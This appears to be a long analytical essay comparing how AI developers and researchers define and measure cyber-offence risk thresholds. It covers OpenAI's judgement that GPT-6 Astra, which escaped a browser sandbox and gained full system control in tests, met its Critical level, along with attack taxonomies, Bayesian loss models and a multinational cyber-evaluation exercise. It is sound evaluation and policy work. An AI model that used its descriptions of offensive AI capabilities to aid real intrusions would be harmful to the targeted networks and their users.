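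An experiment wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose that 20 of 100 novices complete a simulated attack with a search engine, and 30 of another 100 complete it with an AI model. The success rate is ten percentage points higher with the model, a relative increase of 50%. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the success rates were the same with 1,000 people in each group, the difference would almost certainly be real, but a company would still have to decide whether it was large enough to matter.

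The size of the uplift also depends on what people could use instead of the model. Amazon counts only uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools". If those tools include open-weight models, the uplift from a new closed model shrinks as open-weight models improve, even if attackers are becoming more capable overall. For biological weapons, some companies have avoided this problem by comparing their models with what was available in a fixed year. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and for novel weapons Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023. None of the cyber thresholds in the February table sets a year for the comparison.

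The companies also have different attackers in mind. Amazon's example of a moderately skilled person is someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. Microsoft's thresholds range from low-skilled attackers to well-resourced experts, while the other four companies' thresholds in the table don't specify a skill level. An expert using a model that makes many mistakes might spot them and save weeks of work, while a novice would get stuck. Such a model could therefore be dangerous without crossing Amazon's threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frameworks generally include little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these may be able to do the most harm.

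Companies are no more precise about targets. OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" for Critical, but the extracts don't explain the difference. Meta is more specific and gives the example of a fully patched network with multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in more than one way. But the FMF finds little consensus on what counts as best practice in security. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives one example of a hardened target, a simulated company network whose design has passed a security review.

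Finally, it's unclear how to count many small attacks. The FMF leaves open whether uplift should be cumulative, so that helping many novices could matter as much as helping one group carry out a huge attack. Meta includes widespread fraud, which may not involve breaking into anything, and OpenAI's High threshold is about scale. But OpenAI also lists losses of more than $1 billion from "a single incident" among the severe harms it wants to prevent. Twenty thousand separate break-ins costing $100,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses without fitting that description.

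### One model under six thresholds

The table shows how I expect each company's February wording would apply to a hypothetical model. This model reliably exploits known vulnerabilities and sometimes finds new ones, but fails against well-defended networks.

| Company | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Unclear | Whether the new vulnerabilities are high-value, and whether a moderately skilled person gets material help in finding and exploiting them |
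| Anthropic | Unclear | Whether the model "significantly" enhances destructive attacks |
| Google | Unclear | How much expected harm the model would add |
| Meta | Probably not crossed | Whether it can reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular software, and whether it is good at fraud |
| Microsoft | Probably High, possibly Critical | What counts as "meaningful" uplift |
| OpenAI | Probably High, not Critical | Whether it automates enough of the discovery and exploitation |

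Microsoft's and Meta's thresholds differ the most. Microsoft's highest level, Critical, covers meaningful uplift for low-skilled attackers in finding and exploiting "major vulnerabilities", which don't have to be new. A model that lets novices easily exploit serious known flaws arguably provides that uplift. Exploiting known flaws isn't enough for Meta. The same model could be below all of Meta's thresholds if it can't take over a well-protected network and only occasionally finds new flaws, without reliably exploiting critical ones before defenders patch them.

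OpenAI would not rate the model Critical, because it fails against well-defended networks, but could still rate it High if it automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so the decision would fall under the compliance framework.

More testing would resolve some of these cases. Evaluators could find out how valuable the new vulnerabilities are, or test the model on fraud. Whatever the results, Microsoft would still have to decide what "meaningful" means, and Google would still have to decide how much additional harm is enough.

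### What counts as evidence

The Frontier Model Forum says a single evaluation is unlikely to show clearly that a model has crossed a threshold, so companies should use several evaluations and other evidence to decide whether it has. Nobody yet knows exactly which combination is sufficient.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends bottleneck assessments, which test whether a model can overcome the obstacles that currently hold attackers back. Under the approach it described in 2025, a developer can first compare a new model with an older one that it considered safe. If that comparison is inconclusive, the developer looks for bottlenecks that the new model fails to remove. If it finds none, it can run a threat simulation, in which participants work through a large part of a realistic attack with and without the model. In practice, developers may run these assessments in parallel or in a different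 order.

Suppose experts believe that most criminals are held back because they can't write reliable exploits. If the model can't write them either, the bottleneck remains, and the developer has reason to think the risk is low even if the model were widely available. If the model can write them, attackers may still face other obstacles, so the developer tests further or adds safeguards as a precaution. This argument depends on the experts choosing the right bottleneck. Criminals who can buy exploits, for example, don't need a model that writes them. A threat simulation relies less on such assumptions, but it takes more work.

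For cyber, the FMF lists five capabilities that may indicate that a model has reached one of the two core thresholds. The model should be able to do them significantly better than other available resources:

- help plan an attack, for instance by collecting information about a target
- discover a new zero-day exploit, or help someone do so
- develop complex malware, or help someone do so
- gain higher privileges inside a system, or help someone do so
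- attack a hardened target on its own from start to finish

The list gives companies something more concrete to test, but it still uses the vague words "significantly" and "hardened". The capabilities also differ greatly in seriousness. The FMF gives gathering public information about cyber threats as an example of help with planning, and Microsoft rates a model that can do only that as Low. The FMF warns, however, against looking at any of the five capabilities in isolation.

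### OpenAI's decisions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). After this increase, OpenAI said in December that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It deployed the first model that it treated as High in February 2026, so it hadn't put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at that level despite its 76% score.

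OpenAI later placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical. On 7 August 2026 it announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work on it that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

By 1 September the company had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three main pieces of evidence:

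- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known vulnerabilities.
- Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, all in the JavaScript engine V8. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it had discovered during the test.
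- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox, which is supposed to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer. On the operating system it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is strong evidence, and much more informative than a CTF score, but it doesn't match the threshold word for word. Critical requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", while the detailed expert results cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have more evidence that it can't publish without helping attackers. Either way, the company had to judge whether success on these systems showed that Astra could do the same on many others, and it took the more cautious view.

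Despite the verdict, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It gave more limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it couldn't rule this out. A model that the company "treats as" High may therefore be weaker than one it has found to meet the definition, even though both get the same safeguards.

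### How much to leave to judgement

Companies have good reasons for not tying thresholds to a particular score. Anthropic argues that AI is changing too fast to specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a score on ExploitBench, for example, it would have had to rely on a test it suspected of contamination. Relying on judgement also lets a company act before the evidence is complete, as OpenAI did in August.

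METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that a threshold can be numerical, though. It sets one for models that can carry out damaging attacks by themselves at about the cost of hiring experts. A model crosses the threshold if it solves, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR offers this as an illustration, not a recommendation.

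Even this number does not specify the token budget. UK AISI's estimates for the best models changed so much with the budget that a company might get a different result just by choosing another one, unless the threshold also fixed the budget.

The main argument against relying on judgement is that the companies are judging themselves. A developer that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to decide that its uplift isn't "significant". The Future of Life Institute complains that company frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

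Judgement also gets harder as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

Vague wording can also hide disagreement about where the threshold should be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. It also objects that High requires automation, because AI might massively boost human attackers before it can automate their work. The objection is only partly right, since OpenAI lists automation as one way of removing bottlenecks and doesn't clearly exclude others. But the wording leaves readers, including competitors that want to apply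 the same standard, unsure whether other ways count.

Companies could remove much of this vagueness and still weigh all the evidence flexibly. They could specify the attacker's skill, describe a hardened target and choose a fixed date for comparing tools. They could also publish the scores that prompt a closer look. OpenAI already sets performance levels in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, then considers further evidence such as expert red-teaming. If every company published those levels and the test procedures behind them, outsiders could see when a model had reached one and ask why the company still judged it to be below the threshold.

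## Taxonomies built from attacks and attackers

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy starts from the kinds of test that companies run, whereas several research groups start from attacks. They first work out which steps an attacker has to complete, which of those are difficult and who the attacker might be, then choose or interpret tests.

Most of these taxonomies borrow from two frameworks that security professionals already used to describe attacks by humans. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious software), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives, such as stealing files. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour. It lists 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or staying hidden, and the techniques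 attackers use to achieve each one.

### Google DeepMind's search for expensive steps

Finding a zero-day can take experts months, which puts some attacks out of reach for all but well-funded groups. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is that it could make such expensive steps cheap. They suggest that evaluators could track this risk by following the cost of a basket of attacks, much as economists measure inflation by following the price of a basket of goods. Their framework has four stages.

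In the first stage, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident data from Google's security business Mandiant. They looked for attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven archetypes: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications), SQL injection and cross-site scripting (two ways of attacking web applications), and zero-day attacks.

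In the second stage they looked for bottlenecks, the phases that take an attacker the most time and money. Besides searching Mandiant's data, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 historical attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, without AI. The experts estimated the days of work and the expenses for each phase. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%, while exploitation was a bottleneck in four and took 10%.

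The third stage matches evaluations to the bottlenecks. Versions of the paper describe the 50 challenges differently. According to the revised version, used here, the researchers took them from the private library of CTFs at Pattern Labs, the testing firm now called Irregular. In the fourth stage, evaluators run the tests and estimate how much the model reduces the cost of each phase. The researchers call this estimate a cost differential score.

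The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could enter up to 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of the 50. It solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30% in malware development, 11% in information gathering and 6% in vulnerability exploitation. The researchers conclude that evaluators often overlook evasion and similar skills, where AI shows significant potential.

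They may be right about the neglect, but the scores are weak evidence for the potential. If each challenge belongs to only one group, the percentages correspond to 6 successes out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16. The researchers suggest that the model may have done better at evasion because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands, so the gap could come partly from the task format. The model is also long out of date, so the study is now mainly useful for its method.

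The researchers didn't fully carry out that method. They report solve rates and a heatmap of potential cost reductions, but no cost differential scores. A defender can't tell from a 30% solve rate in malware development how much cheaper malware has become, because that also depends on how long a person would need for the same tasks.

The bottlenecks also depend on the attacker. The experts estimated how many working days a typical cyber expert at Google would need, and the researchers converted those days into money using a salary of $500,000. A beginner would probably get stuck at different steps, and a criminal gang in a low-wage country would pay much less for the same work.

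### Irregular's skills and surroundings

Irregular sells evaluations to AI laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in how the field defines them. It has nevertheless published one of the more carefully reasoned lists of offensive skills. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, in version 1.1 of April 2025, has five main capabilities:

- Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance, both from outside a network and from inside it.
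- Developing malware and other tools.
- Execution and tool usage, which includes "living off the land", or attacking with whatever is already on the machine.
- Operational security, both during an attack and after someone has discovered it.
- Infection vectors, the ways of getting into a system, from exploiting vulnerabilities to deceiving people.

The taxonomy's main principle is to separate what an attacker does (the capability) from the environment where it happens (the domain), such as mobile phones or industrial control systems. Reconnaissance before an attack, for example, is very different from reconnaissance by an intruder who is already inside. The Frontier Model Forum uses "domain" for the skill itself, so two evaluators could both report testing a model "in three domains" when one means three skills and the other means three environments.

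Irregular also lists "cyber-strengths", rare advantages that let attackers work on a much larger scale or reach targets that would otherwise be safe. Examples include breaking common encryption and getting hold of Microsoft's internal documentation for Windows. Having the documentation isn't a skill, but it could greatly shorten the time needed to write an exploit.

The taxonomy leaves out programming, although Irregular thinks it probably correlates with hacking ability. The company argues that if evaluators counted every related skill, they would have no clear place to stop and could end up including English. It also says that many cyber tasks already test programming indirectly and that others in the industry measure it enough.

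Irregular leaves planning off its list for a similar reason: it isn't unique to cybersecurity. This omission is harder to accept for anyone who wants to predict what a model could do, because weak planning, as Irregular concedes, commonly holds models back. Two models with the same listed skills could perform very differently on a cyber range if only one could keep track of a long attack.

Parts of the taxonomy have already spread. Rodriguez and colleagues break down their results using terms such as "attribution evasion", "artifact prioritization" and "malware as infrastructure", all of which appear in Irregular's list. The challenges probably came from Irregular with these labels already attached. A popular supplier can create a common vocabulary this way without any negotiation between laboratories. The document would be awkward as a formal standard, though, because its licence doesn't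 allow others to publish altered versions or use it commercially.

### The attacker behind the test

Evaluators also have to assume something about the attacker, whether or not they write it down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies of 12 developers. Five of the policies don't describe a cyber attacker. Among the others, Google DeepMind's mentions well-resourced state actors and OpenAI's mentions "professional hackers". The most specific is Magic's, which develops AI for programming. One of its examples is an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months of time and $1 million worth of computing.

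Two laboratories can therefore seem to measure the same risk while one has a student in mind and the other an intelligence service. The choice of attacker also affects scoring. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects the time and money that an attacker has. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is about 23% in five attempts and over 99% in a hundred. The model is therefore nearly reliable for an attacker who can make a hundred attempts without getting caught, but it will usually fail for one who can make only five.

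Zhang proposes describing every assumed attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several levels. Developers would choose the attacker's levels before running an evaluation, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. This would prevent developers from quietly picking the attacker who makes the result look best.

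Zhang uses ratings of companies' environmental and social performance to show what happens without a common framework. A study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that the ratings of six agencies correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, and that 38% of the divergence came from differences in which attributes the agencies assessed. An investor who saw only the final ratings couldn't tell that the agencies had assessed different attributes.

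A standard profile wouldn't require developers to agree on which attacker matters most. Amazon could keep focusing on moderately skilled individuals and Google DeepMind on state actors, but readers would see at once that their results concern different attackers. This makes Zhang's proposal easier to accept than a common threshold. It still depends on developers being willing to publish, and Zhang notes that major developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not described the attackers they worry about. These developers also have the least control over who uses their models.

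### One task in four schemes

The schemes would record the same event very differently. Suppose an AI agent has broken into a company's server through an ordinary user account. It finds an administrator's password in a forgotten script and uses it to take full control of the machine. Security professionals call this privilege escalation.

- The Frontier Model Forum would file the task under network operations, and add a method such as "cyber range". A reader would learn what kind of test it was, but not how the agent got the password or whether it saved an attacker any effort.
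- Rodriguez and colleagues would assign it to a phase of the attack and try to measure the time or money saved. That helps a defender decide where to spend money, but the saving depends on whose costs the evaluator uses for comparison.
- Irregular would call it living off the land, because the agent used something it found on the machine, and could add the type of environment. The label describes the skill precisely. It doesn't show at what point in an attack the skill was useful, or how much it helped.
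- Zhang would record the skill, money, time and support of the person assumed to be using the agent, and nothing about the task.

Even within one scheme, the task can be hard to place. The Cyber Kill Chain has no phase for privilege escalation. Rodriguez and colleagues list "Exploitation for Privilege Escalation" under delivery, although an attacker normally has to be inside a system before gaining higher privileges there. In Irregular's taxonomy, the category depends on the method. If the agent had gained the same control by exploiting a flaw in the operating system, the task would count as vulnerability exploitation, which belongs to infection vectors. Measuring how often a model gains higher privileges would therefore require results from both categories.

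An evaluator could use all four schemes at once, since they don't contradict each other. The results would be easier to interpret, although tasks with the same labels could still differ in difficulty.

### Whether a capable model is a dangerous one

A more serious objection applies to all capability tests, however well evaluators classify them. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a risk assessment must identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. Evaluators identify a hazard when they choose a capability to test. The score gives some evidence of how reliably a model could cause that hazard, but little evidence of whether attackers will choose to use the model or how much harm they would do.

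Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims, is easy to use and gets past defences. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, for example, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a sudden drop in phishing that year after a provider of free web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails probably isn't what limits phishers. Some scammers may prefer clumsy emails, because only the most gullible people reply to them.

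The two researchers, both at Cisco, also tested chatbots as assistants to hackers. They wrote 100 technical questions based on ATT&CK techniques, 16 of them on privilege escalation, and phrased them neutrally, as an attacker might. They also wrote a version of each question that revealed the malicious purpose. They put the questions to three models five times and checked the answers by looking for expected strings of text or by running the code the model wrote.

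| Model | Answered the neutral question | Answered when the purpose was clear | Correct on the neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 64% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 68% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 81% | 33% |

The models answered over 90% of the questions and got about half of them right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk as moderate, though those figures alone might suggest that the models were dangerous. The assistants sped up techniques that attackers already knew, but didn't let beginners carry out whole attacks or professionals attack on a much larger scale.

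The study also shows how much wording affects a safeguard evaluation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with only 8% of the blunt cybercrime requests from HarmBench, an existing benchmark. However, the comparison makes the safeguards look somewhat weaker than they are, because many of the neutral questions have innocent uses. A system administrator, for example, may need to know how to wipe a disk.

The weakest part of the paper is the step from the scores to a verdict of "moderate", which rests on the researchers' judgement about what attackers would find useful, not on a study of attackers. The verdict also applies only to chatbots that answer questions, and the researchers warned that automation could change it. By November 2025 Anthropic had reported a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. This doesn't refute the general argument, because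 evaluators learned about the campaign from an investigation of real misuse, not from a benchmark score.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the best argument for testing capabilities broadly, which is that nobody can reliably predict which ones will become dangerous. A test of something that attackers don't yet use can serve as an early warning. They accept that their framework probably misses important factors, but reply that researchers can't study everything and need some way to set priorities. The disagreement is partly about purpose, because a score can be a useful warning long before it can be used to estimate expected harm reliably.

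### Arguing from scores to safety

One way to connect scores with harm is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues proposed a template for inability arguments, in which a developer claims that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

The developer first describes how the model could contribute to serious harm. For each kind of harm, it chooses proxy tasks that stand in for what an attacker would need the model to do, specifies how to test the model on them, and presents the results. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't run a ransomware attack by itself. One piece of evidence could be that the model repeatedly failed to gain administrator privileges on realistic company machines, even when testers tried hard to elicit the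 capability.

The advantage is that critics can dispute a particular step. They might argue that the developer overlooked a way of causing harm, that the machines in the test were harder to break into than real ones, or that the model would have succeeded with a better scaffold. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the template for the related point that benchmarks only estimate the capabilities an attacker might use.

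An inability argument works only while the model fails capability tests, so it can't be used for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has already judged to meet its Critical threshold. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the remaining harm is acceptable, and a low score on a capability test can't support either claim.

### Turning scores into probabilities

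Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose instead to estimate the harm directly. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, they criticise companies for treating thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs and suggest using Bayesian networks to estimate how likely a model is to create an intolerable risk.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has several possible states, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second variable's states depend on the state of the first. For phishing, the variables might include the quality of the messages, how well attackers can personalise them and how many they send. When new evidence arrives, such as a benchmark score, software recalculates the other probabilities. Researchers can also work backwards from a risk threshold to see which changes would be most likely to push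 the risk over it.

Some of the evidence for such a network is good. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails from an automated AI system, the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Other evidence is much harder to use. Jackson and colleagues also report that the Anti-Phishing Working Group counted 311% more phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2020. But that period began more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so the increase can't show how much AI contributed.

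Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), including Adam Swanda, who co-wrote the objection to capability scores, had already built networks for nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They began with Google DeepMind's list of archetypes but found that it didn't cover whole attacks. Phishing, for instance, is only one step. Each of their scenarios specifies an attacker, a target and a sequence of ATT&CK tactics. The attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states, on a five-level scale developed by the research organisation RAND.

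For each scenario they estimate the expected loss per year:

expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its probability of success is a product. If s₁ to sₙ are the steps and B is the model's benchmark score, then

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

The second term, for example, is the probability that the attacker completes step 2 after completing step 1, with help from a model that has score B.

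For ransomware attacks on small companies, the researchers' most likely values without AI are 10 groups of attackers and 200 attempts per group each year, or 2,000 attempts in total. The remaining numbers are invented. If attackers have a 30% chance of getting in, then a 60% chance of gaining higher privileges, a 50% chance of spreading through the network and an 80% chance of encrypting the files, the whole attack succeeds 7.2% of the time, or 144 times a year. At $500,000 per success, the expected annual loss is $72 million.

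If a model raises the chance of gaining higher privileges from 60% to 90%, the attack succeeds 10.8% of the time and the expected loss rises to $108 million. If gaining privileges already worked 95% of the time, even a perfect model could raise the expected loss by only about 5%. The importance of a given benchmark score can therefore vary greatly between kinds of attack.

The hard part is estimating how a benchmark score changes each of these probabilities. Murray and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. They described a hard task from one of the benchmarks to cybersecurity experts and asked how likely an attacker would be to succeed at each step with a model that could solve that task. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, covering only the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies.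 For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

The results suggested that the best models of 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. In the one scenario where the researchers could compare them, the simulated and human experts gave similar probabilities. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates.

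Phishing by hobbyists showed the largest increase in risk from the 2025 models, although neither benchmark tests social engineering. Those estimates probably reflect Claude's existing assumptions about AI and phishing more than the benchmark scores. AI seemed to reduce the risk in two scenarios, partly because Claude gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average.

The networks also simplify the attacks. Murray and colleagues treat privilege escalation as a single step that either succeeds or fails, even if the attacker has to do it on several machines. An agent that takes control of half the machines would count as a failure, though it might still do a lot of damage.

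Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They publish the numbers to help experts pinpoint where they disagree with each other, which is also the main benefit of Zhang's attacker profiles. For example, two companies with similar networks could find that they agree about what a model can do but not about how many criminals would use it. Better data might resolve that disagreement, but it wouldn't determine how large an expected loss is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a decision for society, not statisticians.

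## The 2025 joint cyber test by several government institutes

In 2025, several governments in the International Network ran a joint test in which they gave the same AI agents the same hacking puzzles and varied the settings to see how much the scores changed. The Network released a summary on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). A full report followed later that year, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*, and the contributors published it as a paper in 2026.

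This was the Network's third joint exercise. UK AISI led its cybersecurity strand, and Singapore led a strand that tested in nine languages whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information.

### Why the organisers put method first

The Network already knew that institutes can easily get different results when they test the same model. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Singapore measured a score of 89.9% and the US 96.4%. The teams compared their code and transcripts, and found that they had set different token limits and extracted the final answers in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In the second exercise, Britain ran the cyber tests alone and the members agreed on the prompts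 beforehand, which saved time (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

Two setups for testing a hacking agent can differ in many more ways than two setups for a maths quiz, because the agent takes many steps, uses tools and depends on a simulated computer. Agent testing was also new. The organisers therefore cared more about problems of method than about how well the models did, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They identified the models only as Model E and Model F. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) gives the main aim as improving testing methods, "not ranking models".

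### The design

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis. The United States isn't on the list of participants, although the institutes used CAISI's version of Cybench and the agents that came with it.

Both models were openly available. They attempted two public collections of CTF tasks: the 40 professional-level tasks in Cybench and 79 easier ones in Intercode. The scaffold let the agent type commands, run Python, edit text, submit a flag or give up. Each model tried every task ten times, so one full pass took 1,190 attempts.

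| Setting | Baseline | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 |
| Tokens per attempt | 2.5 million | 5 million; other limits simulated |
| Attempts per task | 10 | Other numbers estimated from the same runs |
| Prompt | Default | Extra reasoning instructions; step-by-step reasoning with an example |
| Tools | Bash (the command line) and Python | No Bash tool; no Python tool |

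The institutes changed one setting at a time. They then used HiBayES, a statistical framework from UK AISI, to estimate all the effects together. In simplified form, their preferred model describes the chance p of solving a task as

g(p) = task within benchmark + AI model + token limit + tools + prompt + temperature + (AI model × temperature)

Here g maps probabilities onto an unlimited scale so that the effects can be added. The last term allows temperature to affect the two AI models differently.

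### What moved the scores

The choice of benchmark affected success rates the most. With the default prompt and a temperature of 1.0, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively.

Among the settings, only temperature had a clear effect, and only on Model E. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. A token that is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is about 54 times as likely at 0.55 and about 7 times as likely at 1.15. On Intercode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 led Model E to try 142% more distinct tool commands, but its average score fell by 39%.

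Temperature hardly affected Model F, probably because of two other settings. These limited it to the 64 most likely tokens (top-k) and to the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability (top-p), which excluded very unlikely tokens even at a high temperature. Model E had neither restriction, so the same temperature allowed much more randomness in its output.

The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both name Model F as the model that got worse at higher temperatures, but the detailed results and the statistical analysis point to Model E. Somebody probably swapped the labels.

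The institutes studied token limits by reusing completed attempts, without repeating every test. They counted an attempt as a success at a lower limit only if it had succeeded within that limit. Both models' success rates had mostly levelled off before 1 million tokens. Doubling the limit to 5 million barely improved Model E's success rate on Cybench, even though it ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts there. Model F ran out in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts, and the institutes had no Cybench results for it at 5 million.

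This result was soon out of date. In March 2026, UK AISI reported that newer models had solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", no model it tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Seah and colleagues had warned that more capable models might behave differently. They advised evaluators to find the point of diminishing returns on a comparable model and set the budget beyond it. That advice is still useful, but evaluators have to find that point again as models improve.

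Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so five attempts would have been almost as informative as ten. The choice of scoring rule could have affected the results more. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. Pass@10 would count all of those tasks as solved, because it requires only one success in ten attempts.

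Neither alternative prompt helped. On Intercode, Model E's score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with the extra reasoning instructions and 62.8% with the example. Model F's fell to 55.6% and 50.8%, respectively. The statistical analysis found no significant effect of the prompt, but two variations are weak evidence about prompting in general. In the 2024 exercise, scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, and the highest came from the American team, which had spent more time on its prompt.

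Removing an agent's direct access to Python or Bash had only a small effect on success because the institutes left both programs on the machine. Agents without the Python tool ran Python from the command line, and agents without the Bash tools ran commands from inside Python.

The workarounds took more effort. Without the Python tool, Model F reportedly used 372 million more tokens on Intercode, an increase of 120 times. Those figures imply that the 790 baseline attempts used only about 3 million tokens in total. Yet Model F hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt in about 4% of attempts, or roughly 30. Unless the two analyses counted tokens differently, at least one figure must be wrong.

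### What the transcripts revealed

The researchers read transcripts, searched them for particular patterns and had a language model scan some of them. The two models failed in very different ways.

Model E tended to get stuck more than Model F. It repeated exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of attempts, compared with 12.4% for Model F, and restated almost the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55.3%, compared with 3.6%. Model F gave up early in about 40% of its failed runs, compared with under 10% for Model E. Model F also called at least one tool that didn't exist in a third of attempts. Model E made such calls, including to a tool named "person in charge", in only 2% of attempts.

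A score of zero doesn't distinguish between these failures, but the difference matters for elicitation. Model F might have solved more tasks if the institutes had taken away its option to give up. That probably wouldn't have helped Model E much, since it already kept going without making progress.

Some failures were caused by problems with the test environment or the task instructions. Both agents failed Intercode's Task 7 on all ten attempts. The researchers found that the agent had tried to download a file but the virtual machine couldn't find the website's address, although the file opened normally in an ordinary browser. Task 79's instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail.

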